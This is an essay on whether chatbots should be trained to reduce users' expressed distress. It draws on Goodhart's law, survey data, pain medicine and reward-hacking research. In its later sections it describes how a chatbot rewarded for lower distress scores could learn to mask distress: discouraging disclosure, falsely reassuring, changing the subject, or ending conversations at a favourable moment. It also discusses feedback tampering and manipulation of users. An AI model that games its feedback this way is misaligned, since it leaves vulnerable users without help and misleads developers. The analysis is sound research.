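# When AI lowers expressed distress but not its causes

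## What expressed distress is and how a score of it can mislead

Expressed distress is the part of a person's suffering that others can observe in what the person writes or says, the number they pick on a scale, their face, and their voice. A text chatbot has almost no other evidence of how a user feels. Developers who want a chatbot to comfort people can count how often users sound better at the end of a conversation than at the start, and train the system to raise that count. But users can sound better for reasons that have little to do with whether they are better off.

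In an invented example, a student is two months behind on rent. At one in the morning, after another email from the landlord, they tell a chatbot that they cannot cope. The chatbot asks how bad it is on a scale from 0 to 10, and the student answers 8.

Felt distress is the suffering the student experiences, the dread and the tight chest. Nobody else can observe it directly. Expressed distress is what the student communicates, here the message and the score of 8. The cause of distress is whatever produces or maintains the suffering, in the person's situation, body or habits of mind. The obvious cause here is the unpaid rent, but a week of bad sleep and a conviction that asking the university for money is shameful may be making the distress worse.

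The student's 8 is honest, so felt and expressed distress match. But the same student, with the same dread, might have typed that they were a bit stressed about money. Showing less distress than one feels, for any reason, is called masking. Some people do the opposite and write more desperately than they feel because they want someone to take them seriously.

### How the score can fall

The student's score may come down because the cause of the distress has gone away, which is the outcome that helps most. The chatbot helps the student find the university's hardship fund, fill in the form and write to the landlord. The fund pays the arrears, the student stops feeling dread, and their messages express less distress. This takes days or weeks. At the end of the first night almost nothing has changed, and the student may well be upset after spending an hour listing debts on a form.

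The student may also come to see the situation differently, which psychologists call reappraisal. If they believed the landlord could evict them the next morning, they may learn that eviction where they live takes a court order and several months. Their felt distress then falls for a good reason, and a calmer student can better deal with the debt. The benefit depends on the new view being true. If the chatbot persuades the student that landlords rarely act on unpaid rent, the student will feel just as relieved but will be in more danger than before. Sometimes a habit of mind is itself a cause of the distress, as when shame keeps the student from applying to the fund. In that case, helping the student see asking for help differently addresses the cause.

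Relief can be temporary. The chatbot's warm replies help the student feel less alone and fall asleep, but the distress returns when the landlord next emails. The relief still has value, because the student did feel better for a while and a night's sleep may be what lets them ring the landlord in the morning. If they don't ring, they have the same problem a day later.

The student may also feel just as bad as before but hide it. Perhaps every mention of dread brought the same stock advice, or they felt like a burden and wanted to end the conversation politely. So they type that they feel better now and pick a 3. This doesn't help them, and it hides information that the chatbot, or a friend or counsellor reading the conversation, would need to offer more help.

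Finally, the student may stop writing. The log then contains no further distress, and a poorly designed scoring rule will count that as calm. But the student may have gone to bed, phoned a sister, or decided that nobody can help. Whether they are better off depends on which of these happened, and the log doesn't record that.

Some made-up numbers on the student's own scale show how poorly a single reading distinguishes these outcomes. The numbers for the student who stops writing describe the worst case, in which no other help arrives.

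| What happens | Score at end of chat | Felt distress at end of chat | Felt distress two weeks later | Rent two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hardship fund pays | 7 | 7 | 2 | Paid |
| The student learns that eviction is months away | 4 | 4 | 4 | Owed |
| Relief comes and passes | 3 | 3 | 8 | Owed |
| The student hides the feeling | 3 | 8 | 8 | Owed |
| The student stops writing | None | 8 | 8 | Owed |

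A developer who sees only the first column of numbers cannot tell passing relief from hidden distress, and the conversation that got the rent paid has the highest distress score. This is partly a problem of timing. A second rating two weeks later would rank the hardship fund best and show which relief did not last, but it would still miss a student who kept hiding their distress.

A distress score can also rise because a conversation is going well. If the student comes to trust the chatbot enough to add that they have been skipping meals, their messages express more distress, but useful help becomes more likely.

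### Proxies, rewards and Goodhart's law

A score of expressed distress is a proxy, something people measure in place of what they care about. The post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes a true goal from a proxy that people have seen correlate with it. Measuring a proxy is a reasonable way to learn about the goal. If a university surveyed its students every term and the average distress score fell by half, it would have good reason to think that something had improved.

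The difficulty begins when the proxy becomes a reward, which in machine learning means the number that training teaches an AI system to increase. If the reward is a fall in expressed distress, training makes more frequent whatever replies came before such falls, by whichever route the falls came about. The arithmetic for masking is short. Write F for felt distress, E for expressed distress and M for the amount of masking, so that

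E = F − M.

A five-point drop in E can come from a five-point drop in F, a five-point rise in M, or a combination of the two. A reward computed from E is the same in every case.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

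Neither wording explains why this happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant argued that the name covers several distinct failures, which they sorted into four kinds. The regressional kind needs only an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of someone who drafts basketball players on height alone. Similarly, anyone who selects the calmest-sounding conversations will partly be selecting people who always write calmly. In the extremal kind, optimization leads to conditions where the old correlation no longer holds. Mildly cheerful messages may be a fair sign of a good week, but a user who never writes an unhappy word in a year is unlike anyone in the data that made the proxy look sound. In the adversarial kind, somebody games the proxy on purpose, as a chatbot would if it asked users to rate their mood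 generously.

The student's case is mainly an example of the causal kind. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes this kind as a non-causal link between proxy and goal, so that intervening on one may not change the other. The student's case does have a causal link, but it runs in one direction, from the arrears to the dread to the message. As long as nobody interferes, a calm message is decent evidence that the rent is under control. Steering the student towards cheerful topics, for instance, makes the message calmer without changing the dread or the arrears. Soothing the student also reduces the dread, but the arrears remain.

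A proxy and a goal can also move together because a third factor causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from the training of language models. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model (a program that scores answers in place of a human judge) may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting for its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. In a conversation about distress, the counterpart might be politeness. Users may tend to close with thanks because a chatbot has helped them or because they were brought up to be polite, but prompting them for thanks doesn't help them.

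In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which pushing a measure too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, and in particular on how often that discrepancy is very large. When extreme discrepancies are common enough (a "long tail"), optimizing the measure can work against the goal. In the student's case, the discrepancy corresponds loosely to M. A very low score still means fairly low distress if people only shade their answers by a point or so, but if a few people hide almost everything, the lowest scores will include some of the people in the worst trouble.

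### What a developer can record

None of the signals within a developer's easy reach is felt distress itself, and they stand at different distances from it.

A thumbs-up records the user's opinion of a chatbot's reply at that moment, which is only indirect evidence of how the user is doing. The student might give one to a kind sentence but not to the link to the hardship fund. Many users never give one, so those who do may be unusual.

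A mood rating is a person's own report of how they feel, like the score from 0 to 10 that the chatbot asked for. The change in this rating over a conversation looks like a measure of how much the conversation helped. Of all these signals, the rating comes closest to felt distress, because the person feeling it supplies the number. But it depends on whether that person is willing to answer honestly and on when they are asked.

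Sentiment analysis software rates each message from negative to positive, so the developer gets a score without having to ask the user anything. The accuracy of these scores is disputed. They also reflect only what the user writes. If a student stops mentioning rent and asks for help with an essay, the new message is neutral and the score improves, even if the rent is still a problem.

Companies collect engagement metrics for every product, such as time spent, messages sent and return visits the next day. These measure use, and more use doesn't consistently mean either more or less distress. A student who talks until four in the morning may or may not be making progress on their budget, and one who leaves after five minutes may have found the form they needed.

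The last signal comes from a simulated user, a language model that plays someone in distress and outputs an emotion score after each of the chatbot's replies. Developers can run thousands of these conversations without exposing anyone to a bad reply. But the score is one model's estimate of how a person would react, and the simulated user has no real problem, such as unpaid rent, whose outcome could later prove the estimate wrong.

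All of these signals can improve while the student's rent stays unpaid. This basic weakness exists before any training starts, and training on the signals adds other problems.

### How many people use AI for emotional support

*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a preprint, describes 584 adults who use generative AI. Of these, 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. Gawel (2026) reported the study in November for the medical news site Healio, under the headline *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*. The figures are narrower than that headline. The researchers drew their sample from an online panel of Israelis aged 18 to 70 in November 2025, counted even a single conversation, and did not assess whether the conversations helped or harmed (NEWSru.co.il, *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической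 помощью. Израильское исследование*, 2026).

In the study's sample, distress was the main predictor of using AI for support. People high in attachment avoidance, meaning discomfort with relying on others, sought support from AI less than others did at the same level of distress. If the pattern holds elsewhere, developers who score emotional conversations are studying an unusually distressed group of users that lacks many of the people least inclined to ask for help.

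Surveys of whole populations, which include people who never use chatbots, give lower numbers. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Use for emotional support varies widely by age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

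The use of AI for mental health advice appears to be growing fast among young Americans. Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, interviewed Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School, whose team surveyed 1,727 people. Nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 now use AI this way, up from one in eight a year earlier, and most of them had told neither a parent nor a doctor. For those who haven't, only the chatbot may be in a position to detect that a calm message does not fit the rest of what they have said.

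*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes an English survey of 24,132 students, most aged 11 to 18, at schools and colleges mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. Only 2.7% had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year, which is lower than the American result. The data date from early 2025 and the schools were not a random sample, which may explain some of the difference. Differing definitions probably explain more. Dolan cites a 2026 review in which published estimates ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users, with no agreement on what counts as emotional support.

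Of the English students who rated the support they got from a chatbot, 55.9% called it helpful and 12.8% unhelpful. But 63.2% of the chatbot users had wanted more support than they got, although 92.1% had also had help elsewhere, such as from friends, family or health services. A developer who collected only the helpfulness rating would have seen a fairly satisfied group of users.

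## The case for aiming at what people say they feel

In the English survey, most of the students who used chatbots said, when asked, that they had wanted more support. Session lengths and sentiment scores would not have revealed this. People who think a chatbot should aim at what its users say they feel can cite cases like this. They can accept that a single rating may mislead, but they would respond by asking more often and more carefully. They think any other target replaces the sufferer's opinion with somebody else's. If the student with the unpaid rent says that their distress has fallen from 8 to 3, then on this view the conversation helped, unless the student later says otherwise.

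### Who can say how someone feels

Distress is an experience that only the distressed person has. In *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues (2022) argue that the feeling of fear is the fear itself, and that a racing heart and the urge to flee are responses to threat that often accompany it. Many scientists instead treat the feeling as one component of fear among several. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues attribute decades of disappointing drug research partly to the neglect of feelings. Drug developers tested compounds on the behaviour and physiology of animals, assuming that the effects would carry over to human feelings, and found few effective new treatments.

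Their main evidence is that self-reported fear and other measures of fear don't always agree. Under threat, some patients report intense fear while their heart rate stays normal, and others show the reverse. Beta-blockers can slow the heart and steady the hands without necessarily reducing anxiety. Even in the most optimistic estimates they cite, self-report shares 27–28% of its variance with the other measures, a correlation of about 0.5.

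Poor agreement alone doesn't show which measure is wrong. In 2018, the neuroscientists Fanselow and Pennington argued that one brain structure, the amygdala, generates all three kinds of response, and that verbal reports are the noisiest of them. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues reply that self-report got its bad name from studies that mostly asked people why they had acted as they did, or what their long-standing beliefs were, and people are often wrong about both. No comparable evidence discredits what people say about a feeling they are having now, apart from cases of rare neurological conditions and deliberate deceit. They conclude that self-report is "the only valid indicator of fear as a subjective experience."

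That argument deals with error, but a student who masks distress by politely picking a 3 knows how they feel. The same paper cites research in which men reported weaker negative emotions than women even when their bodies reacted strongly, and they may have felt less or just reported less than they felt. People's reports are also authoritative only about their feelings, not the causes. The student can be right about the dread and wrong about whether the landlord or the lack of sleep is keeping it going.

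Pain medicine has gone furthest in building this authority into its rules. The International Association for the Study of Pain noted in 1979 that pain is always subjective. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) added that a person's report of an experience as pain "should be respected." The 2019 draft had used stronger wording, that the report should be "accepted as such and respected." The final notes also describe words as only one of several ways to express pain, since infants and many people with disabilities cannot describe theirs. During the revision, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues objected that the old definition conflated what it is to be in pain with how to tell that someone is in pain. The case for self-report needs a claim about each, because the fact that suffering is an experience does not by itself make a person's report the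 best evidence of it.

The better argument for the second claim is that researchers have to check the alternatives against what people report. According to *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018), a brain measure tracks perceived pain only if it accounts for the subjective experience, and in most circumstances asking the patient is simpler. Similarly, *Electronic monitoring of self-reported mood* (2016) concludes that after a century of research, no single biological measurement of mood does as well as the person's own experience. A developer who replaces ratings with software that scores voices or messages still needs someone's ratings to show that the software works.

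### When clinicians discount a report of pain

Second-guessing what people say they feel has often harmed people in pain. *Race and Ethnicity and Prehospital Use of Opioid or Ketamine Analgesia* (Brunson, Miller and colleagues, 2023) examined 4.8 million US ambulance responses to injuries from 2019 to 2021. About 1.3 million of the patients rated their pain at 7 or more out of 10, and 36.8% of these received an opioid or ketamine. With pain score, age, region and other factors held equal, Black patients' odds of receiving either drug were about half those of white patients (an odds ratio of 0.53). The ratio was the same for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Crews recorded a pain score for Black patients almost as often as for white patients, so the gap did not arise mainly because nobody had asked.

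The records can't show why the crews acted differently. Some patients may have declined opioids for fear of addiction, and 15.6% of the records lack the patient's race. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, attribute the undertreatment of Black patients to two likely causes: doctors underestimate the pain, which is a form of disbelief, and they undertreat pain even when they have recognized it.

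There is direct evidence that doctors can underestimate patients' pain. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016), in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, cite a study that compared doctors' estimates with patients' own ratings. Doctors underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients. In their own experiment, 222 white medical students and residents read two mock cases, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient. Half thought that one or more false claims about biological differences, such as Black people having thicker skin, were at least possibly true. Those who endorsed more of the claims rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and recommended less accurate treatment for the Black patient. Those who endorsed few rated the Black patient's pain higher and showed no bias in treatment.

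The pattern is less uniform outside emergencies. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Prescribing of Pain Medication* (2024) reports mixed results for Black patients in primary care. In *Inequities in Opioid Administration by Race and Ethnicity for Hospitalized Patients* (2025), which covers 13,058 hospital stays, Black patients received a higher average dose of opioids than white patients before statistical adjustment (81 against 58 morphine-equivalent milligrams a day) but a lower one after it (83 against 128). The larger dose is also not always the right one. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that doctors overprescribe to white patients as well as underprescribing to Black ones.

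Doctors who doubt what patients say they feel can also miss a physical cause. HealthExec's *Want less bias in medical AI?* reports that the physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Eric Topol argue for training medical AI on what patients say. Their example is an algorithm trained to predict patients' reported knee pain instead of doctors' readings of their X-rays. The patients' reports contained information that the experts' standard severity grades had missed, so the algorithm explained more of the pain than the grades did. The gain was especially useful for Black patients and patients with low income or little education.

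### Session-by-session scores in therapy

Therapists can use patients' reports during treatment. In routine outcome monitoring, patients regularly fill in a standard questionnaire, often at every session, and the therapist sees how the scores change. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviews the practice. Some systems compare each patient's scores with a curve based on earlier patients and warn the therapist when someone is doing much worse than expected ("not on track"). Some also supply support tools, such as further questionnaires and instructions for finding out what has gone wrong.

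Therapists need the warning because they tend to be optimistic. In one study the review describes, clinicians picked out 3 of 550 patients as likely to get worse, but 40 had worsened by the end of therapy.

More than sixty studies have tested such feedback, and eleven meta-analyses have pooled different combinations of them. De Jong, Rognstad, Østergård, Pejtersen and Kendrick led five of the larger meta-analyses. Their effect sizes are the difference, in standard deviations, between the symptoms of patients treated with feedback and those treated without it.

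| Team led by | Studies | Patients | Effect for all patients (95% interval) | Effect for patients not on track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Jong | 58 | 21,699 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.20) | 0.17 |
| Rognstad | 39 | 13,807 | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.21) | 0.29 |
| Østergård | 18 | 2,910 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.41) | 0.21 |
| Pejtersen | 13 | 1,697 | 0.13 (0.001 to 0.26) | Not reported |
| Kendrick | 12 | 3,696 | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.16) | 0.22 |

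An effect of 0.15 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient with feedback does better than about 56% of patients without it, compared with 50% if feedback had no effect. For patients not on track, feedback combined with support tools has an effect of between 0.35 and 0.49. Feedback also reduces dropout. Whether the gains last is less clear. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* (2013) cites an earlier meta-analysis of twelve studies that found a short-term effect of 0.10 and no detectable effect at follow-up.

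Poor use may partly explain the weakness. In one trial, a third of clinicians never opened a feedback report. But de Jong and colleagues also cite studies of patients with severe disorders in which feedback had no effect or possibly did harm, and one in which warnings without advice on what to do next seemed demoralizing.

A more important limitation here is that, in most of the trials, the questionnaire that therapists saw was also the main measure of success. Patients who repeatedly fill in the same form for a therapist they like may start to answer less candidly, and de Jong and colleagues accept that this could account for some of the effect. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* (2026), the protocol for a new trial, still lists the problem among the field's weaknesses.

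### Learning from users instead of annotators

Developers commonly train chatbots on the judgements of annotators, who are paid to compare replies under written guidelines. In the Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that annotators don't share the goals and circumstances of ordinary users, so training on their choices serves "proxy preferences defined by researchers." They argue that developers should instead train chatbots on feedback from the people who use them.

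The objection has some force for distress. An annotator might prefer the reply that lists the most debt charities, even though the student has already called them. But Han and colleagues counted heart reactions instead of asking users how they felt. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The researchers call hearts a practical proxy, and because hearts mainly capture a positive tone, they kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' judgements. Even so, their most heavily trained version started saying goodbye for no reason. Hearts, like thumbs-ups, aren't reports of distress, so the reasons for trusting what people say they feel don't apply to them.

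### Users who defend validating chatbots

Some users say a chatbot helped them through a crisis. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. They examined sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Many users complained about it, but others said ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognize abuse, criticize themselves less or get through autistic meltdowns, and some said it had saved their lives.

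One of these users cited the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who held that a therapist should accept clients without judging them. Another defended a woman going through a divorce, who had found ChatGPT helpful though it never challenged her, by arguing that outsiders don't know her inner experience.

The posts can't show how common such help is. Noshin and colleagues estimate from a count of emotional words that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy and 9% negative, but they warn that these figures are rough. Users also described harms. One with health anxiety said they asked for illness statistics, got them without question and spiralled further. Self-reports are also weaker evidence about causes, as in "it saved my life", than about present feelings. Still, the testimony gives developers reason to hesitate before removing warmth that people in distress say they rely on.

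### Informing a helper and training a system

When a patient in monitored therapy rates their distress at 8, the therapist learns that the treatment isn't working and can change it, so the patient has a reason to answer honestly. If the rating is instead used as a training reward, an 8 makes the model less likely to give replies like the ones before it. Unless the developer has arranged something else, nobody reads the rating and offers the student more help. The trials of routine outcome monitoring tested only the use in therapy, and found a small benefit when a human professional interpreted the scores.

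The argument from authority partly applies here. If a developer must reward something, it favours a person's own rating over sentiment software or a simulated user. But Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues rely on a definition of validity under which a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the result. A distress rating meets this definition even when some people mask, because felt distress (F) still affects the score (E) in the equation E = F − M. The definition allows other things, such as masking, to affect the score too, and training will reinforce any that do.

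The history of disbelieved pain applies less well here, because those patients said they were suffering and clinicians acted as though they were suffering less. That history is a strong reason to believe the student's 8 but a weaker reason to believe the 3, where the danger is accepting too readily that all is well. The knee algorithm did learn from patients' reports, but it predicted pain scores that patients had already given, so it could not influence them. A chatbot can influence the student's score because it talks to the student before the student picks a number.

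Defenders of self-report reasonably reply that experts' ratings and behavioural measures can also become misleading when an AI is trained on them, and that they lack the authority of the sufferer's own account. If people aren't candid with the chatbot, someone else can ask them in private, and asking again later can show whether their relief has lasted.

Because this view treats people's reports as final, only those reports could refute it, not heart rates or experts' opinions. Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot trained on end-of-chat ratings or to the same chatbot without that training. An independent interviewer would then question both groups in confidence, that evening and again some weeks later. If the first group rated themselves calmer at the end of the chat but told the interviewer that evening that they felt no better than the second group reported feeling, the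 training would have taught the chatbot to get people to mask their distress. If the first group reported feeling better than the second that evening but not weeks later, the result would be less damaging to the view, because a developer could reward the later answers instead. But if those later, confidential answers also stopped matching what people said elsewhere once a developer began to reward them, the view would fail as a guide to training.

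## The case that such a target rewards hiding distress

One objection to training a chatbot on people's reports of how they feel is that a chatbot rewarded for lower distress ratings is likely to get people to mask their distress. Someone can raise this objection and still agree that a chatbot should reduce suffering and that people know best how they feel.

Training reinforces whatever replies precede a better score, whether or not they helped. If students who get brisk, cheerful replies happen to report less distress, training makes the model brisker, even if the model plans nothing.

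Masking distress also often takes less time and effort than helping. Getting the rent paid takes a form, some bank statements and perhaps a two-week wait, whereas the student needs only a second to type a 3 instead of an 8.

Finally, the chatbot talks to the person who scores it. *REALab* (2020), a paper on AI systems that interfere with their own feedback, argues that a system can influence any feedback it receives, including a user's answer to "how satisfied are you with the current situation?" *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls this feedback tampering and warns that language is a persuasive way to do it. A system optimized for total user satisfaction may also steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, according to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). For example, a student who wanted the rent sorted out might come to want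 only reassurance about it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced manipulation of this general kind in models trained on simulated users.

### An example with ten units of effort

Suppose a chatbot has 10 units of effort to spend on a conversation, each perhaps one exchange of messages. The student's distress starts at 8. A unit spent on causes, such as the hardship form, lowers felt distress by 0.3, but only after a week. A unit spent on masking lowers the number the student reports by 0.5 at once and leaves the feeling alone. If c is the number of units spent on causes, then

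score at the end of the chat = 8 − 0.5 × (10 − c)

felt distress a week later = 8 − 0.3 × c

| Units on causes | Units on masking | Score at end of chat | Felt distress at end of chat | Felt distress a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Moving one unit from causes to masking lowers the score at the end of the chat by half a point but leaves the student 0.3 points worse off a week later. If the developer rewards a low end-of-chat score, training pushes the chatbot towards the bottom row.

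The exact rates hardly matter. Work on the causes doesn't change the score that evening, so masking would score better even if each unit of it lowered the reported distress by only 0.01. This result assumes that the two kinds of effort compete and that real help never lowers reported distress before the chat ends. The second assumption is too strong. A student who learns that eviction takes months feels better immediately, so a chatbot trained on the score would also learn to give that kind of help. The example covers only help that takes longer to have an effect.

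### Paying for one task at the expense of another

Economists have studied the same problem in employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Some teachers may also cheat to raise the scores. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a ninth-grade teacher who had given students test answers to improve her performance rating.

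In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. The worker is content to work up to some point without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor neglects these entirely. Under a fixed wage, the contractor works the comfortable amount and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, every hour of careful work reduces the bonus, and the contractor puts all the effort into speed, so the best contract has no bonus.

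If lowering a distress score is like finishing on time, and working on the causes is like working carefully, the model suggests that even a weak reward for lower scores may be worse than none. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this lesson to AI in general, arguing that designers should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward because they can't reward the other things that matter. It repeats the example of a repair shop that rewarded mechanics for completed repairs, which led them to mislead customers about what their cars needed. Like a chatbot, a mechanic can influence the person whose answer determines the reward.

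Unlike finishing on time, which has some value to the homeowner, masking has no value to the student. Holmstrom and Milgrom cover this case in a footnote on workers who manipulate the measure. In that case, the employer should set the incentive by weighing the effort wasted on manipulation against the genuine work the incentive encourages.

In the model, rewarding the measured task is also safer when work on it makes the unmeasured task easier. For example, the case for rewarding test results is stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking. Comfort may work like this, since a calmer student can find the bank statements and fill in the form. Masking distress does the opposite, because a student who claims to be fine gives the chatbot less information about the problem.

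The comparison needs some adjustment because a chatbot doesn't have the contractor's wish to be at home. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, replace the contractor's preferences with a number λ, between 0 and 1, which measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour in place of the developer's real objective. A quality that the evaluation misses keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight. Suppose comfort and practical help are equally valuable, and the benefit of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation scores only comfort, at its true value, and λ is 0.5, the chatbot spends 8 of its 10 units of effort on comfort and 2 on practical help, when the best division is 5 and 5.

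In this model, practical help shrinks but doesn't disappear, because returns diminish. Wang and Huang call such distortion inevitable under any incomplete evaluation. But their proof compares the system with one that divides its effort perfectly, and doesn't show that users end up worse off than they would without training.

### Four things a chatbot could learn to do

A chatbot trained this way could learn to discourage the student from confiding in it. When the student mentions skipping meals, their messages sound more distressed, so the chatbot gets less reward for the replies that drew this out. Over training, it might ask fewer follow-up questions, or answer every worrying detail with the same paragraph of helpline numbers. The student would then find that telling it things isn't worth the trouble, even if it never told them to stop.

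Reassurance also earns reward, and false reassurance earns as much as true reassurance if the student believes it. The chatbot can falsely claim that landlords rarely act on unpaid rent, whatever the student's landlord intends. Other students won't believe the claim but will agree out of politeness, masking their distress.

The chatbot could also improve a sentiment score by changing the subject, for instance to the student's essay. A mood rating is harder to change this way, although a student may well give a lower number after twenty minutes on an essay than after twenty minutes of listing debts.

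Or it could end the conversation at a good moment. Distress goes up and down over an evening. Suppose the student would rate it 8, then 6, then 4, then 7. A chatbot that says good night after the third rating gets credit for a fall of four points, and one that keeps talking gets credit for a fall of one. The student has the same night either way. (A developer who rewards time spent has the reverse problem, a chatbot that won't let the student go to sleep.)

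A good friend might do any of these things, since someone exhausted at one in the morning may need to change the subject or go to sleep. This makes the behaviour hard to spot in a single transcript. The evidence would be a change in frequency, for instance if a newly trained version changed the subject just after students mentioned rent more often than the old version did.

### Whether a little optimization is safe

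Defenders of the score can reply that people who report less distress usually feel less. If the correlation is strong, a developer could train lightly on the score and stop before the correlation weakens.

A constant error in reported distress is harmless. If every student understates their distress by two points, the ranking of conversations stays the same, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selecting on such a score can't systematically make things worse. Random error also does little damage. If masking follows a bell curve, varies as much as felt distress, and is unrelated to both felt distress and the chatbot's replies, then selecting for reports one point lower still yields felt distress half a point lower on average.

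The danger comes from errors that the chatbot's own replies produce. In the ten-unit example, suppose a group of chatbots all split their effort evenly but differ in their total effort. One that spends 2 units has a score of 7.5 and later felt distress of 7.7, while one that spends 10 has 5.5 and 6.5. Score and felt distress correlate perfectly across the group. If training then changes how a chatbot divides its effort, the score can fall to 3 while felt distress rises back to 8. Gentle training would help if it first made the chatbot try harder, but would hurt from the start if it first taught masking.

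In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. A proxy correlates with the true goal under a system's ordinary behaviour, but optimizing the proxy produces worse results on that goal than the ordinary behaviour did. In a simulator of diabetes patients, optimizing a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin lowered a health score from −72.6 to −599.0 (in thousands, where higher is better). When they trained a language model on a small reward model, its true score, as judged by a larger reward model, fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour, the true score rose to 16.94, so restrained optimization helped, although the gain was much smaller than the loss without the penalty.

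They also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under ordinary behaviour and D a measure of how far the new behaviour has moved from it, and count gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √(1 − r²) × D).

With r = 0.8, the square root is 0.6. If the score improves by 1 while D is 1.2, the true gain is at least 0.35. If D is 2, the bound no longer guarantees any gain. To use the bound, a developer would have to know how well reports correlate with felt distress, which nobody can observe directly. D must also cover the situations the system gets into, not only its individual actions. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step still took patients far outside the healthy range. A chatbot could similarly drift over weeks of conversations by moving on only a little sooner in each reply.

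How much optimization is too much? In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a large "gold" reward model play the human judge and trained smaller proxies on its choices. They then optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell. When they generated n replies and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed

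R = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures the distance from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The peak comes at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. They fitted the curve on up to 1,000 replies and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

More data increases the amount of optimization a proxy can support, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that this amount grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles it. Some proxies also bring no improvement even early on. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so stopping early would have gained nothing.

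Mathematical work gives the objection some support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under fairly general conditions, some proxy improves on the present state of affairs if the system optimizing it is weak enough. The proof doesn't show that a mood rating is such a proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that when a measure's errors follow a long-tailed power law, a correlation of 0.9 with the goal justifies selecting no more strictly than the top 49%, and that selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With bell-shaped errors, there is almost no such limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso tested existing reward models and found errors of the milder type.

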